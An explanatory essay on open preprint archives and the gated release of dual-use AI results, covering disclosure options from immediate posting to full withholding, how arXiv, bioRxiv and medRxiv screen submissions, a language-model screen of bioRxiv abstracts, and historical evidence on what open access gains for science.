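# Open preprint archives and restricted publication of dual-use AI results: what the history of open access shows

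## What is an open archive, and what does it mean to gate a result?

An open archive is a website where researchers post papers that anyone can read for free. The best known is arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991 and now holds more than three million papers. bioRxiv is a similar archive for biology. Papers usually go online within days, before outside experts have reviewed them. This raises little concern for most research, but AI systems now produce some results that could help a criminal or a hostile state. Some developers and governments withhold such results, delay them, or share them only with chosen people. These practices are called gated release, and they restrict who can see a result, or how much of it, either temporarily or permanently.

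### From manuscript to reader

Researchers traditionally publish their results in journals. A researcher sends a manuscript to an editor, who asks a few experts in the field to read it critically, a process called peer review. If the researcher's answers to the experts' objections satisfy the editor, the journal publishes the paper. This often takes months, sometimes more than a year, and many journals then charge readers or their libraries for access.

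A preprint is a research paper made public before peer review. The author uploads it to an archive, moderators check that it is relevant and scholarly (a much lighter test than peer review), and it goes online. Most authors also send the same work to a journal. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in the life sciences, describes the two channels as working in parallel, with the preprint making the work public quickly but without validation, which the journal provides more slowly.

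Open access is a wider term than open archive. It means that anyone can read the research online for free, however it is made available. A journal that charges its authors instead of its readers also provides open access, but it may be as slow as any other journal. An open archive makes research both free to read and available sooner.

Posting a paper to an archive also involves fewer people than publishing it in a journal. A journal's editor and several reviewers see a worrying paper long before the public does, and any of them can object. With an archive, the author mostly decides whether to publish, and nobody can retrieve the copies other people have already downloaded.

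### Dual-use results and capability results

A dual-use result is a finding that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. An older sense of the term contrasts civilian with military uses. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) applied both senses to AI and suggested that researchers in areas of special concern should assess a paper's risks before publishing it. Results can be dual-use to different degrees. A better way to find bugs helps both people who repair software and people who want to break into it, and to a lesser extent, so does much of ordinary computer science.

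Arguments about whether to publish such a result tend to focus on the offence-defence balance and independent rediscovery. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the offence-defence balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a field such as cybersecurity. In practice, an author with a finished paper has to judge which side publication would help more. Independent rediscovery matters because someone without access to the withheld result may find it anyway, in which case secrecy will only have delayed its spread.

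A capability result is a demonstration of what an AI system can do or a discovery made with one. Many capability results have no significant dual use. An AI proof of a theorem about prime numbers, for example, usually harms no one.

### A measurement, a discovery and a model

People who argue about "dangerous AI results" are often talking about different things. An announcement from July 2026 is a useful example because it includes all of them.

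Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody had yet put into use. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is authentic. The attack reduces the estimated computation needed to recover a key for a small version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. This discovery is a fact about HAWK's mathematics and would be true even if AI did not exist.

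Anthropic and academics at three universities also built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that others can use to test how well a language model breaks codes. Researchers call such tests evaluations. A score on the benchmark measures how capable a model is, but does not itself break any cipher.

The model itself, Claude Mythos Preview, can make more discoveries. It also improved the known attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and on weakened versions of some less common ciphers.

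Holding back a discovery is different from holding back a model. Someone else could have found the weakness in HAWK by looking for it. A model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Nobody will arrive at the same billions of numbers by chance, so a rival has to steal them or train a comparable model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That barrier doesn't last, though. They estimated in February 2026 that the best models with freely downloadable weights were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

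Measurements are usually the safest results to publish, but the method behind a measurement can be dangerous even when the score is harmless. To measure a dangerous ability, a tester first has to draw it out of the model. This is usually called *elicitation*, and a good elicitation technique works just as well for someone who wants to use the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, where sharing makes sense, but adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

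### One result, five parts

Imagine that a university group trains a language model to look for flaws in home routers, and that the model finds a way to take over a popular brand from anywhere on the internet. The result comes apart like this:

- The finding fits in a sentence: routers of this brand have a flaw that lets a stranger take control.
- The method is the explanation of how the attack works and how the group got the model to find it.
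- The code is the software that ran the model, together with a working demonstration of the attack.
- The data are the examples on which the group trained the model, and the logs of its tests.
- The weights are the trained model itself. Anyone who has them, and a big enough computer, can set it to work on other devices.

The group can release each part on different terms. It might post the finding at once, so that owners can switch off remote access, but withhold the method until the manufacturer has issued a repair. It might give the code only to security teams that sign an agreement, publish the data without the entries on unrepaired flaws, and never release the weights. A colleague could reasonably object to posting the finding at once, because an attacker could learn where to look from even that one sentence.

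The paper on the archive normally contains the finding and some of the method. Code, data and weights tend to be on other sites, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, so you can't tell much about how open a result is from knowing that a group "put it on arXiv".

Some authors split their results in this way. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) posted a preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, on malicious software that spreads by itself under the direction of an AI model. They made the finding public but removed some of the method. They promised to open their test environment to everyone, and kept the implementation to the research team while they work with their university on a way for vetted researchers to request it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts end up as citations in AI search, publishes its measurements on the grounds that defenders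 need them and manipulators can already buy the know-how, but withholds the templates for generating content.

Data can also have its own terms of access. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting biological data by hazard, with stricter controls on the riskier tiers. Approved researchers would work with sensitive data inside controlled computing environments, under agreements that limit what they may do with it.

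Missing code doesn't always reflect a decision about safety, though. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that hack computers. Of the 27 that released source code or prompts (the written instructions for the model), 70% showed awareness of the dual-use problem, compared with 44% of the 27 that released neither. With so few papers, chance may account for some of the gap. Still, the figures don't suggest that researchers who withheld their code were more worried about misuse, and some of them probably just never got round to preparing it for publication.

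A mistaken release does the most harm when it includes a model's weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible. A hosting site can take its copy down, but copies on other people's machines remain, and users can remove the model's safeguards. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a component is available, from access, which includes the resources and skills people need to use it. For example, the weights of a very large model are of little use to a student with a laptop.

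### The options, from most open to most closed

1. Immediate posting puts everything online for everyone as soon as it is ready. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives the example of EleutherAI, a research collective that released its GPT-J and GPT-Neo language models with all their components.
2. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a weakness first and the public later, typically after a fixed delay. Anthropic gave its attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it on 28 July.
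3. Staged release is publication in steps, with a pause after each to watch for harm. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months.
4. Redaction means publishing the paper with its most dangerous details removed. Guan and colleagues left out, among other things, which tools their AI agent could use.
5. Tiered access gives more to vetted people than to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first.
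6. Full withholding keeps the content from the public altogether, though the holder may admit that it exists. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, told the US government, and published no methods.

The order is only rough, because the options restrict different things. Delay and staging change when readers get a result, redaction changes what they get, and tiered access changes who gets it. Authors can combine these options, as in the worm preprint. Each option also comes in degrees. For AI models in biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a range from fully open weights, through access for vetted researchers, to closed models that outsiders can only query through an API, a channel for sending requests by computer code. Solaiman uses "gated" in a narrower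 sense than the one above, to mean choosing which people get access.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a similar "disclosure ladder" for safety research and puts delay on the last rung, after redaction and controlled access. This order differs from the list above because the delays are of different kinds. Coordinated disclosure normally comes with a date. On Navaie's last rung, authors disclose that the material exists and why it is restricted, then release the rest once the risk has fallen or a remedy exists, which could be next month or never. To keep a delay from becoming indefinite withholding, Navaie would have a committee sign each restriction and set a date or a condition for reviewing it.

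Any gate can also fail. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by letting people use it on a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. A developer can loosen a restriction at any time, but it cannot take back what has already leaked.

The ladder assumes that the evidence for a claim can be published separately from the capability behind it, an idea that matters for open archives generally. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which don't publish how to synthesise a drug but do publish trial protocols and data on side effects, which outsiders can use to judge the drug. It is less clear whether AI results divide as neatly. For a mathematical attack on a cipher, the proof that it works may be most of what an attacker needs.

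Open archives release everything to everyone immediately, so their success doesn't show which of those features produced the benefits. A scientist who wants credit for being first needs a public date. Someone who doubts the result needs the method and probably the code, while the owner of a vulnerable router may only need to know which device to disconnect. We need to use the history of open access to work out which benefits of open archives depend on releasing everything to everyone immediately.

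## What do open archives check before they post a paper?

Before arXiv posts a paper, its moderators check that the paper is scholarly and filed under the right subject. Screeners at bioRxiv and its medical sister site, medRxiv, also consider whether posting a paper could harm the public. They are mainly concerned with harm from false claims, whereas a dual-use result is usually dangerous because it is true.

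### From the mailroom to arXiv

Physicists circulated preprints long before they had an archive. They mailed photocopies of finished papers to colleagues on their mailing lists, who could read them months before the journal's subscribers did. Around 1990 the physicist Joanne Cohn began emailing papers instead. This was practical because physicists wrote in TeX, a typesetting format that stores a paper full of equations as a small text file. Even so, the papers soon filled people's mailboxes.

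In August 1991 Paul Ginsparg set up what became arXiv, a central mailbox at Los Alamos National Laboratory that people could reach from any computer. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons, but the archive served high-energy physics, where a new paper is rarely useful to an attacker. That probably helps explain why arXiv's checks developed around relevance and not safety.

Authors submitted 304 papers to arXiv in 1991 and 97,517 in 2014, according to *Emerging trends in peer review*. By then it also covered mathematics, computing and some biology. Ginsparg had moved it to Cornell University in 2001, after Los Alamos showed little interest. On 1 July 2026 it became an independent non-profit. By October 2026 it was receiving about 32,000 submissions a month, with nearly 30 staff and a few hundred volunteers to handle them.

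### One paper's route onto arXiv

Suppose a doctoral student in the group that found the router flaw wants to post the paper in arXiv's cryptography and security section, where she has never posted.

A student new to arXiv first needs an endorsement. Since 2004 arXiv has required newcomers to a subject to find an established author there who will vouch for them. The endorser should know the student or look at the paper, but doesn't have to verify the work. Her supervisor can endorse her in a few minutes. For years most academics could skip this step because arXiv usually accepted a university email address instead, but it stopped doing so on 21 January 2026. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the new rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026).

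Software then checks the files and looks for signs of poor quality, and the paper joins a moderator's list. Moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the field. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, a moderator typically checks 10 papers a day in about 10 minutes. A moderator who sees no problem does nothing, and the paper goes online.

A moderator who sees a problem can move the paper to another category or recommend that arXiv decline it. Moving it can do damage. Scientific American reported that moderators can use arXiv's "general" categories, which hold a lot of dubious work, to isolate papers they think fall short. Even a few days' delay can matter to scientists racing to be first. Authors can appeal, but the appeal decision is final and comes without feedback. Some have complained that they can't tell why arXiv turned them down.

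If nobody objects, arXiv announces the student's paper on one of its announcement days, Sunday to Thursday, and the paper becomes part of the permanent record. She can withdraw it if she finds a mistake, but arXiv considers requests to remove a paper entirely only when the submitter had no legal right to post it. By March 2026, arXiv had received 2,980,812 submissions and, by its own count, had deleted 156 articles.

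No step in this process requires anyone to ask whether the router's manufacturer has issued a fix. A moderator might notice the problem, and arXiv reserves the right to decline any submission, but moderators aren't expected to look for it.

### The flood of machine-written papers

Ginsparg told Singh (2025) that arXiv's filter was more "career review" than "peer review". An experienced moderator could usually tell at a glance whether an author knew the field. Language models have made this much harder because they write fluent abstracts for papers with huge gaps in their arguments, which a moderator can find only by following the logic. The rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg blamed new submitters for most of the surge.

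arXiv has responded with stricter rules. Since 31 October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles (surveys of other people's research) and position papers (arguments for a point of view) only if a journal or conference has already peer-reviewed and accepted them, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described the change as enforcement of old rules, 404 Media reported. The papers had other places to go. The Stanford Digital Repository, run by the university's library, told Stanford authors that they could post them there immediately.

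In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who don't check what a language model has written for them. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of this, arXiv bans its authors for a year, and a peer-reviewed venue must accept their later papers before arXiv will take them. Dietterich's examples, which 404 Media quoted, included references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in a table with real numbers. A section chair must confirm each ban, according to The Next Web, and authors can appeal. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the requirement for prior peer review typically ends after three accepted papers.

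Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban also catches only careless authors, because anyone who deletes the stray note and fixes the references can still post an empty paper.

Open archives do not post everything they receive. engrXiv, an archive for engineers, declined roughly half of its submissions in 2025 (engrXiv, 2025). But almost all of this screening is meant to protect readers from bad papers, and dual-use results can be more dangerous when the paper is good.

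### viXra, an archive with almost no filter

The physicist Philip Gibbs founded viXra (arXiv spelled backwards) in 2009 for authors who felt that arXiv's moderators had treated them unfairly. The archive requires no academic affiliation and sets no standard of quality. By December 2020 it held 36,321 preprints, slightly more than arXiv now receives in a month. The Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft has written that a paper's appearance on viXra usually means it is unlikely to contain acceptable results.

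viXra's reputation suggests that even arXiv's one-minute check is worth something, since it gives readers some reason to expect that a paper is worth opening. It's less reassuring about dangerous papers. A scientist may ignore everything on viXra, but someone who wants to break into routers can simply try the attack and see if it works. viXra's house rules do forbid "dangerously misleading" content, which on a plain reading wouldn't cover instructions that are dangerous and accurate. An author whom arXiv turns away can therefore go to viXra, or just put the paper on a personal website.

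### Which archives ask about harm?

bioRxiv (2022) describes two rounds of screening. Staff check that a submission is complete, is a research paper with new data, and doesn't identify patients. Volunteer scientists, whom bioRxiv calls Affiliates, then consider two questions: is this biological research, and could posting it as a preprint harm the public? If they are worried, they pass it to the staff, who can consult the archive's founders or outside advisers. About 5% of submissions fail to meet the criteria, for all reasons combined. The process typically takes 24 to 48 hours, so an archive can ask about harm and still be fast.

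medRxiv (2022) puts the same question about harm to volunteer clinicians and health professionals. It typically takes two to four days, and its staff also check for ethical approval and the registration of clinical trials.

The two archives' examples are mostly claims that could mislead people. bioRxiv mentions papers that dispute the link between tobacco and cancer, and medRxiv mentions papers that might discourage people from following public health measures. When medRxiv launched, its founders said they would ask whether a preprint would pose a risk to public health if it turned out to be wrong, MDedge reported.

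Open archives are also aware that people can misuse research. medRxiv's policy lists "dual-use research of concern", the US government's term for life sciences research that someone could readily use to cause serious harm. medRxiv accepts papers only in English because it can't screen for dangerous content in other languages, and in extremely rare cases it has removed papers for legal or safety reasons.

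In BMJ's *Pandemic preprints* (2021), the teams behind bioRxiv and medRxiv wrote that they decline some papers because the work might be a biosecurity threat. They explained that such papers could be dangerous if their conclusions proved wrong, and recommended peer review at a journal instead. That makes sense for a mistaken claim about vaccines, but if a paper correctly explains how to make a virus spread more easily, peer review will only confirm that the method works, unless the journal separately checks for misuse.

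Neither archive will hold an accepted paper until a date the author chooses, so authors practising coordinated disclosure have to delay submission themselves.

arXiv's published reasons for declining a paper include poor scholarship, lack of originality, plagiarism and duplication. They even cover images that might offend people, but they don't mention misuse. The list isn't exhaustive, so arXiv has the power to refuse a dangerous paper without having any stated test for one. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal on an effective altruism forum, argued that a trial of dual-use screening would be worth running even if it failed. A success would give journals and other preprint servers a blueprint to copy, and a failure would reveal blind spots.

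The International Association for Cryptologic Research runs the Cryptology ePrint Archive for papers on codes and ciphers. Its editors decide what to post, checking that a paper seems to be about cryptology and meets some minimal conditions. The archive's short description of this process doesn't mention harm. A strict rule against posting anything useful to an attacker would exclude a good deal of ordinary cryptography, because cryptographers learn which ciphers to trust by publishing attacks on them.

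### What a language model flagged on bioRxiv

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 to see how much worrying biology these checks let through.

The first step was a word filter that searched for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemical agents, along with certain laboratory techniques and policy terms. It kept 2,361 papers (4.5%). Because the list includes SARS-CoV-2, the filter could easily keep an ordinary study of Covid, but it might miss a paper on a newly designed toxin with an unfamiliar name.

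They then gave the 1,000 most recent of these papers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which scored each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the research could help a pathogen infect new species. They ran the test three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged the 232 papers whose average score reached 3 on at least one criterion.

The 23% flagged came from papers that had passed the word filter, which had already removed more than 95% of the bioRxiv papers. If the other 1,361 papers that passed the filter resembled the newest 1,000, the two steps together would flag about 550 papers, or 1% of the total.

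To check the scoring, the team also ran it on 500 random papers from arXiv and 500 from bioRxiv that the word filter had rejected. The average scores were 0.001 and 0.020, compared with 1.162 for the papers that had passed the filter. This shows that the model can distinguish work on pathogens from other work. The controls don't test whether it can distinguish dangerous work on pathogens from routine work, which a screener needs to do.

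The number of flags could depend heavily on which model does the scoring. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the filtered papers an average of only 0.19 flags, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's figure. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual threshold for exploratory work, and none reached 0.80, the usual threshold for reliability. Human experts did not check the flags on any large scale.

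One paper that the method flagged was about how a bat coronavirus infects cells, which matters for predicting outbreaks. It has since also passed peer review and appeared in the journal *PLoS Pathogens*.

Sharma and colleagues say they measured what information is visible, not whether anyone could use it. A would-be attacker still needs laboratory skills and materials. But the most useful details tend to be in a paper's methods section or code, neither of which the study examined. The study shows that many abstracts touch on sensitive subjects, but not how many of the papers are dangerous.

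### Could arXiv screen every paper for misuse?

The main difficulty is that dangerous papers are probably rare. The rates in the illustration below are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

If one in 10,000 of arXiv's 32,000 monthly submissions would give real help to an attacker, that is about three papers a month. An automated screen that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless papers would be impressive. In an average month, it would flag 2.9 dangerous papers and 320 harmless ones, so only one flag in 112 would be correct.

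The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Dangerous papers | Harmless papers wrongly flagged | Dangerous papers caught per month | False alarms per month | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2.9 | 320 | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 2.9 | 1,600 | about 1 in 560 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 29 | 320 | 1 in 12 |

The workload might be feasible. If an expert spent an hour on each flagged paper, the first case would take about 320 hours a month, or two people working full time. The second would take ten full-time people, equal to about a third of arXiv's whole staff. For comparison, moderators' ordinary checks already take something like 530 hours a month, assuming a minute per paper.

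Keeping the experts careful would be harder. Someone who sees more than a hundred false alarms for each real one will be tempted to approve papers without checking them properly. The expert may also need facts that aren't in the paper, such as whether the router's manufacturer has a fix ready. The screen would also delay about 320 harmless papers every month and miss roughly four dangerous ones a year.

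Screening only the riskiest subjects would help. If all the dangerous papers were in categories that receive 3,000 submissions a month, the same screen would raise about 30 false alarms, and one flagged paper in 11 would be dangerous. Better models would also help, because GPT-4.1 is far behind the best ones available now and a newer model could read the full paper instead of the abstract. But a screen that works well on biology won't necessarily work on computer security, and an author can reword an abstract to get past it.

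Sharma and colleagues suggest the much simpler step of letting authors tick a box at submission to declare dual-use content. This would do little about an author who wants to hide it. But the student with the router paper would probably tick the box, and a moderator would then know to ask about the repair before the paper went online.

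## What has open access been shown to gain for science?

The best-supported benefit of openness is that researchers build more on papers, data and materials that were previously expensive or off limits. Most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which events happened to open or close access for some researchers but not others. A randomised trial also found that free papers attract more readers. There is less evidence for the other benefits, and the best-known figures, on citations, probably depend a lot on which papers authors choose to make free.

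Defenders of open access usually have several benefits in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Speed means that readers get a result sooner. If it matters, researchers should be using papers before a journal has published them.
2. Reach means that more people, or different people, can read the work. The cleanest test is to make some papers free at random and count the readers.
3. Credit for being first goes to an author with a dated public copy. To test this, someone would have to compare how often rivals beat authors who post early and authors who wait.
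4. Error checking should improve when more people can look. Evidence would be a count of mistakes found in open and closed papers, and how long each took to find.
5. Building on earlier work should increase when access opens and fall when it closes.
6. Public accountability means that outsiders, such as journalists and patients, can check the research that governments and companies rely on. It would show up as cases where they did so and something changed.

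Only the studies of high-energy physics and COVID-19 preprints concern open archives. The rest cover journal articles, books, gene data, laboratory mice, wartime science and secret patents. They are evidence about openness in general, so applying them to arXiv requires a further argument.

### Do free papers get more citations?

Most studies of open access count citations, the references later papers make to earlier ones. In high-energy physics, the citation gap between papers on arXiv and journal-only papers looks large. *Citing and Reading Behaviours in High-Energy Physics* (Gentil-Beccot, Mele and Brooks, 2009) compared 286,180 papers from 1991 to 2007. In 2008, recent papers both on arXiv and in a journal received on average five times as many citations as those only in a journal.

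arXiv can't be the whole reason, because papers that were only on arXiv did about as badly as papers that were only in a journal. By then, too, nearly everyone in the field used the archive. In two leading journals, only 3.6% of the papers from 1998 to 2007 were missing from it. An author who skips the archive that everyone reads may also be one whose papers few people want to cite.

Comparing papers within a single journal only partly isolates the effect of free access on citations. *Citation Advantage of Open Access Articles* (Eysenbach, 2006) examined 1,492 articles in *PNAS*, an American science journal whose authors could pay to make their articles free. The 212 free articles had a large citation advantage within four to ten months, even after adjustments for the authors' past record, country and field. But authors are more willing to pay for work they are proud of, and no adjustment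 can capture what they thought of their own papers.

A made-up example shows how large this illusion can be. Suppose a field produces 100 strong papers, which get 20 citations each, and 100 weak ones, which get five each, whether or not they are free. Authors make 80 of the strong papers free but only 20 of the weak ones. The free papers then average 17 citations and the others eight, so openness appears to more than double citations even though it has no effect.

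A paper posted as a preprint six months before its journal version also has six more months to be cited. A study that counts citations up to a fixed date will mix the effect of that extra time with the effect of being free to read.

Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008) avoided both problems in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* by choosing at random which articles to make free. The American Physiological Society let them control access to 1,619 new articles in 11 of its journals in early 2007. They made 247 free on publication and restricted the other 1,372 to subscribers for the first year, as usual.

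Over six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads and 23% more distinct visitors, excluding known web robots. But after 9 to 12 months, 59% of the free articles had been cited at least once, compared with 63% of the others. The best estimate was that free access reduced citations by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19% loss to a 10% gain. That range is consistent with a small benefit, but not with the 200% to 700% increases that earlier studies had routinely reported.

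*Open access, readership, citations* (Davis, 2011) extended the trial to 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. After three years, the 712 free articles had no more citations than the 2,533 controls. Stevan Harnad, an information scientist who had found the opposite, objected that the sample was too small and that studies confirming a citation advantage outnumbered the rest by eight to one, according to Physics World's *Study queries open access benefits*. That ratio means little if the confirming studies share the same flaw. Harnad's objection to the sample size is stronger, because Davis and colleagues had designed the first trial to detect differences of about 20%, so it could easily have missed a gain of 5%.

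Davis's explanation is that most people who write scientific papers work at universities whose libraries already subscribe to the journals. The extra readers were probably people who use research but rarely publish it, such as doctors. That is a guess, because download logs don't record who the visitors were or whether they read what they downloaded.

The trial also didn't test the effect of releasing papers months early, which is what an archive does best, because the free and subscription articles came out at the same time.

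### How much sooner do readers get results?

Physicists cite papers on arXiv before journals publish them. Gentil-Beccot and colleagues studied 4,839 articles that five major physics journals published in 2005. By the day of publication, those on arXiv already had 20% of the citations they would have two years later. Many of those early citations would presumably have come anyway, only later, so the figure is better evidence that follow-up work started sooner than that more of it got done.

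They read the preprints too. In October 2008, when the field's main database offered both versions of a paper, users clicked on arXiv more than four times as often as on the publisher's site. Convenience may explain part of this, since the arXiv link opened the paper and the publisher's link usually led to an abstract.

The same team checked whether making a paper free in a journal adds anything once it is on arXiv. From 2007, the *Journal of High Energy Physics* made articles free if an author worked at certain institutions, such as the CERN laboratory. These articles had more citations than the rest, but so did articles from the same institutions before the change. Free access through the journal apparently made no difference to readers who already had a free copy on arXiv.

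An epidemic can end within a few months, before most research on it is published. According to *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19*, 93% of studies of the SARS outbreak appeared after it had ended. Biomedical journals usually take more than five months to publish a submission, so scientists turned to preprints when COVID-19 arrived. By the end of April 2020, about 16,000 papers on the disease had appeared, and more than 6,000 of them were preprints, according to *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links*.

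Journals also prioritized COVID-19 papers and cut their median time from submission to acceptance to six days. So an archive isn't the only way to publish quickly, although a journal can't prioritize every paper.

Most COVID-19 research never went through a preprint archive. Preprints made up over 30% of it in the first two months, but only about 2% to 7% of the journal articles on the disease published between 2020 and 2023 had first appeared as preprints, according to *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*. These figures all concern when papers appeared and don't measure whether any patient got a better treatment sooner.

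### Cheap copies of German science books

Free access did little for the physiologists who write papers, probably because they already had access. The Second World War provides a test with researchers who lacked it.

In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights. It then gave American publishers six-month licences to reprint German science books word for word, as Biasi and Moser explain in an article for the Cato Institute. This broke the copyright owners' monopoly and made the books cheaper. To measure the effect, Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, compared citations to the German chemistry and mathematics books with citations to Swiss ones, which the programme didn't cover.

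Each reprinted book gained 0.202 English-language citations a year, an increase of 67%, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, which published the study. The gain was small in absolute terms, at about one extra citation per book every five years, but it came through scientists at less affluent institutions, where one would expect cheap books to matter. The number of new PhDs also grew more near the reprinted books than further away.

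This is compatible with the physiology trial, because free access should most help the researchers with the worst paid access. A chemist at a poor college in 1943 might have had no copy of the book nearby, while a physiologist at a big university in 2007 could read the article through the library.

### Gene data and laboratory mice

To build on a paper, a researcher may need data or materials as well as the text. Two studies in biology looked at what happened when a company controlled the data or materials.

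Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm, published a draft genome in 2001 and used contracts to protect the 1,682 genes, about 6% of those known, that the public project hadn't sequenced yet. Anyone could view these genes on Celera's website, but companies had to pay substantial fees for the data and negotiate a licence to sell products based on it. By 2003 the public project had sequenced them all, and the restrictions lapsed.

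By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers linking them to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Celera's genes may have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams checked whether research on a gene increased once Celera's rights ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer did worse than genes it held briefly. From all the tests together, she estimated that Celera's rights reduced later research and products by 20% to 30%.

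The restriction was mild. It lasted two years at most, everyone knew it would end, and the data were never secret. Yet the gap was still there years later. But many observers think that competition from Celera made the public project work faster. Williams's estimate leaves that out, so it doesn't show whether science would have been better off without the company.

The mouse study covers the opposite change, from restricted to open. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of genetically engineering mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco, and put strict conditions on academics who wanted to use them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed most of these conditions. Scientists then filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee, instead of needing costly licences and having to report to DuPont every year, according to the American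 Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), an early version of a paper published in 2016, tracked citations to the articles that first described 2,171 types of mice. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite its article, so citations are a decent record of use. After the agreements, citations to the mice they covered rose by 30% relative to citations to mice made by other methods. The effect grew from 22% in the first few years to 43% later. Only 130 of the mice were covered by the agreements, so the estimates rest on far fewer cases than the full 2,171.

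Newcomers accounted for most of the growth. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had cited it rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The new papers also used more keywords that nobody had previously connected with that mouse, a sign that research was going in new directions. Established users had mostly found a way to get their mice under the old rules. The rules kept out people with an untested idea, for whom a costly licence wasn't worth the risk. Anyone drawing up a list of trusted users would find it hard to name such people in advance.

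The agreements didn't seem to reduce the creation of new Cre-lox and Onco mice, which addresses one worry about opening up research tools, that it discourages the invention of new ones.

### What happened when scientists lost touch?

Two wars provide evidence on what science loses when communication breaks down, one through a rupture between countries and the other through deliberate secrecy.

The First World War split the world's scientists into two camps in 1914. Foreign journals arrived very late, conferences excluded enemy scientists or didn't happen, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its partners. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* and found that the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%, relative to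 research from home.

Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers didn't fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists mostly didn't know about the new work, rather than that they read it and refused to cite it out of patriotism.

The team then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on research from their own country. American biochemists, for example, had relied on foreign work much more than American biologists had, and after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%, so losing a few outstanding papers seems to have hurt more than losing many average ones.

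War disrupts science in many other ways, but the result held up when the team allowed for differences in how the war affected each country and field, and when they left out chemists, many of whom were working on weapons. It's harder to say which kind of contact mattered, because scientists lost journals, meetings, letters and collaborators all at once. Posting papers online would restore only some of that.

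Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied government-imposed secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office used emergency powers to issue about 11,200 secrecy orders, barring applicants from disclosing the inventions in their patent applications. The inventions included radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Almost all the orders ended together in late 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

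Gross used that difference to estimate the harm from longer secrecy. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, measured against similar patents that were never secret. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions, because people did eventually use the secret ideas. But firms with a high share of secret patents were more likely to abandon the affected technology, and this effect lasted until at least 1960.

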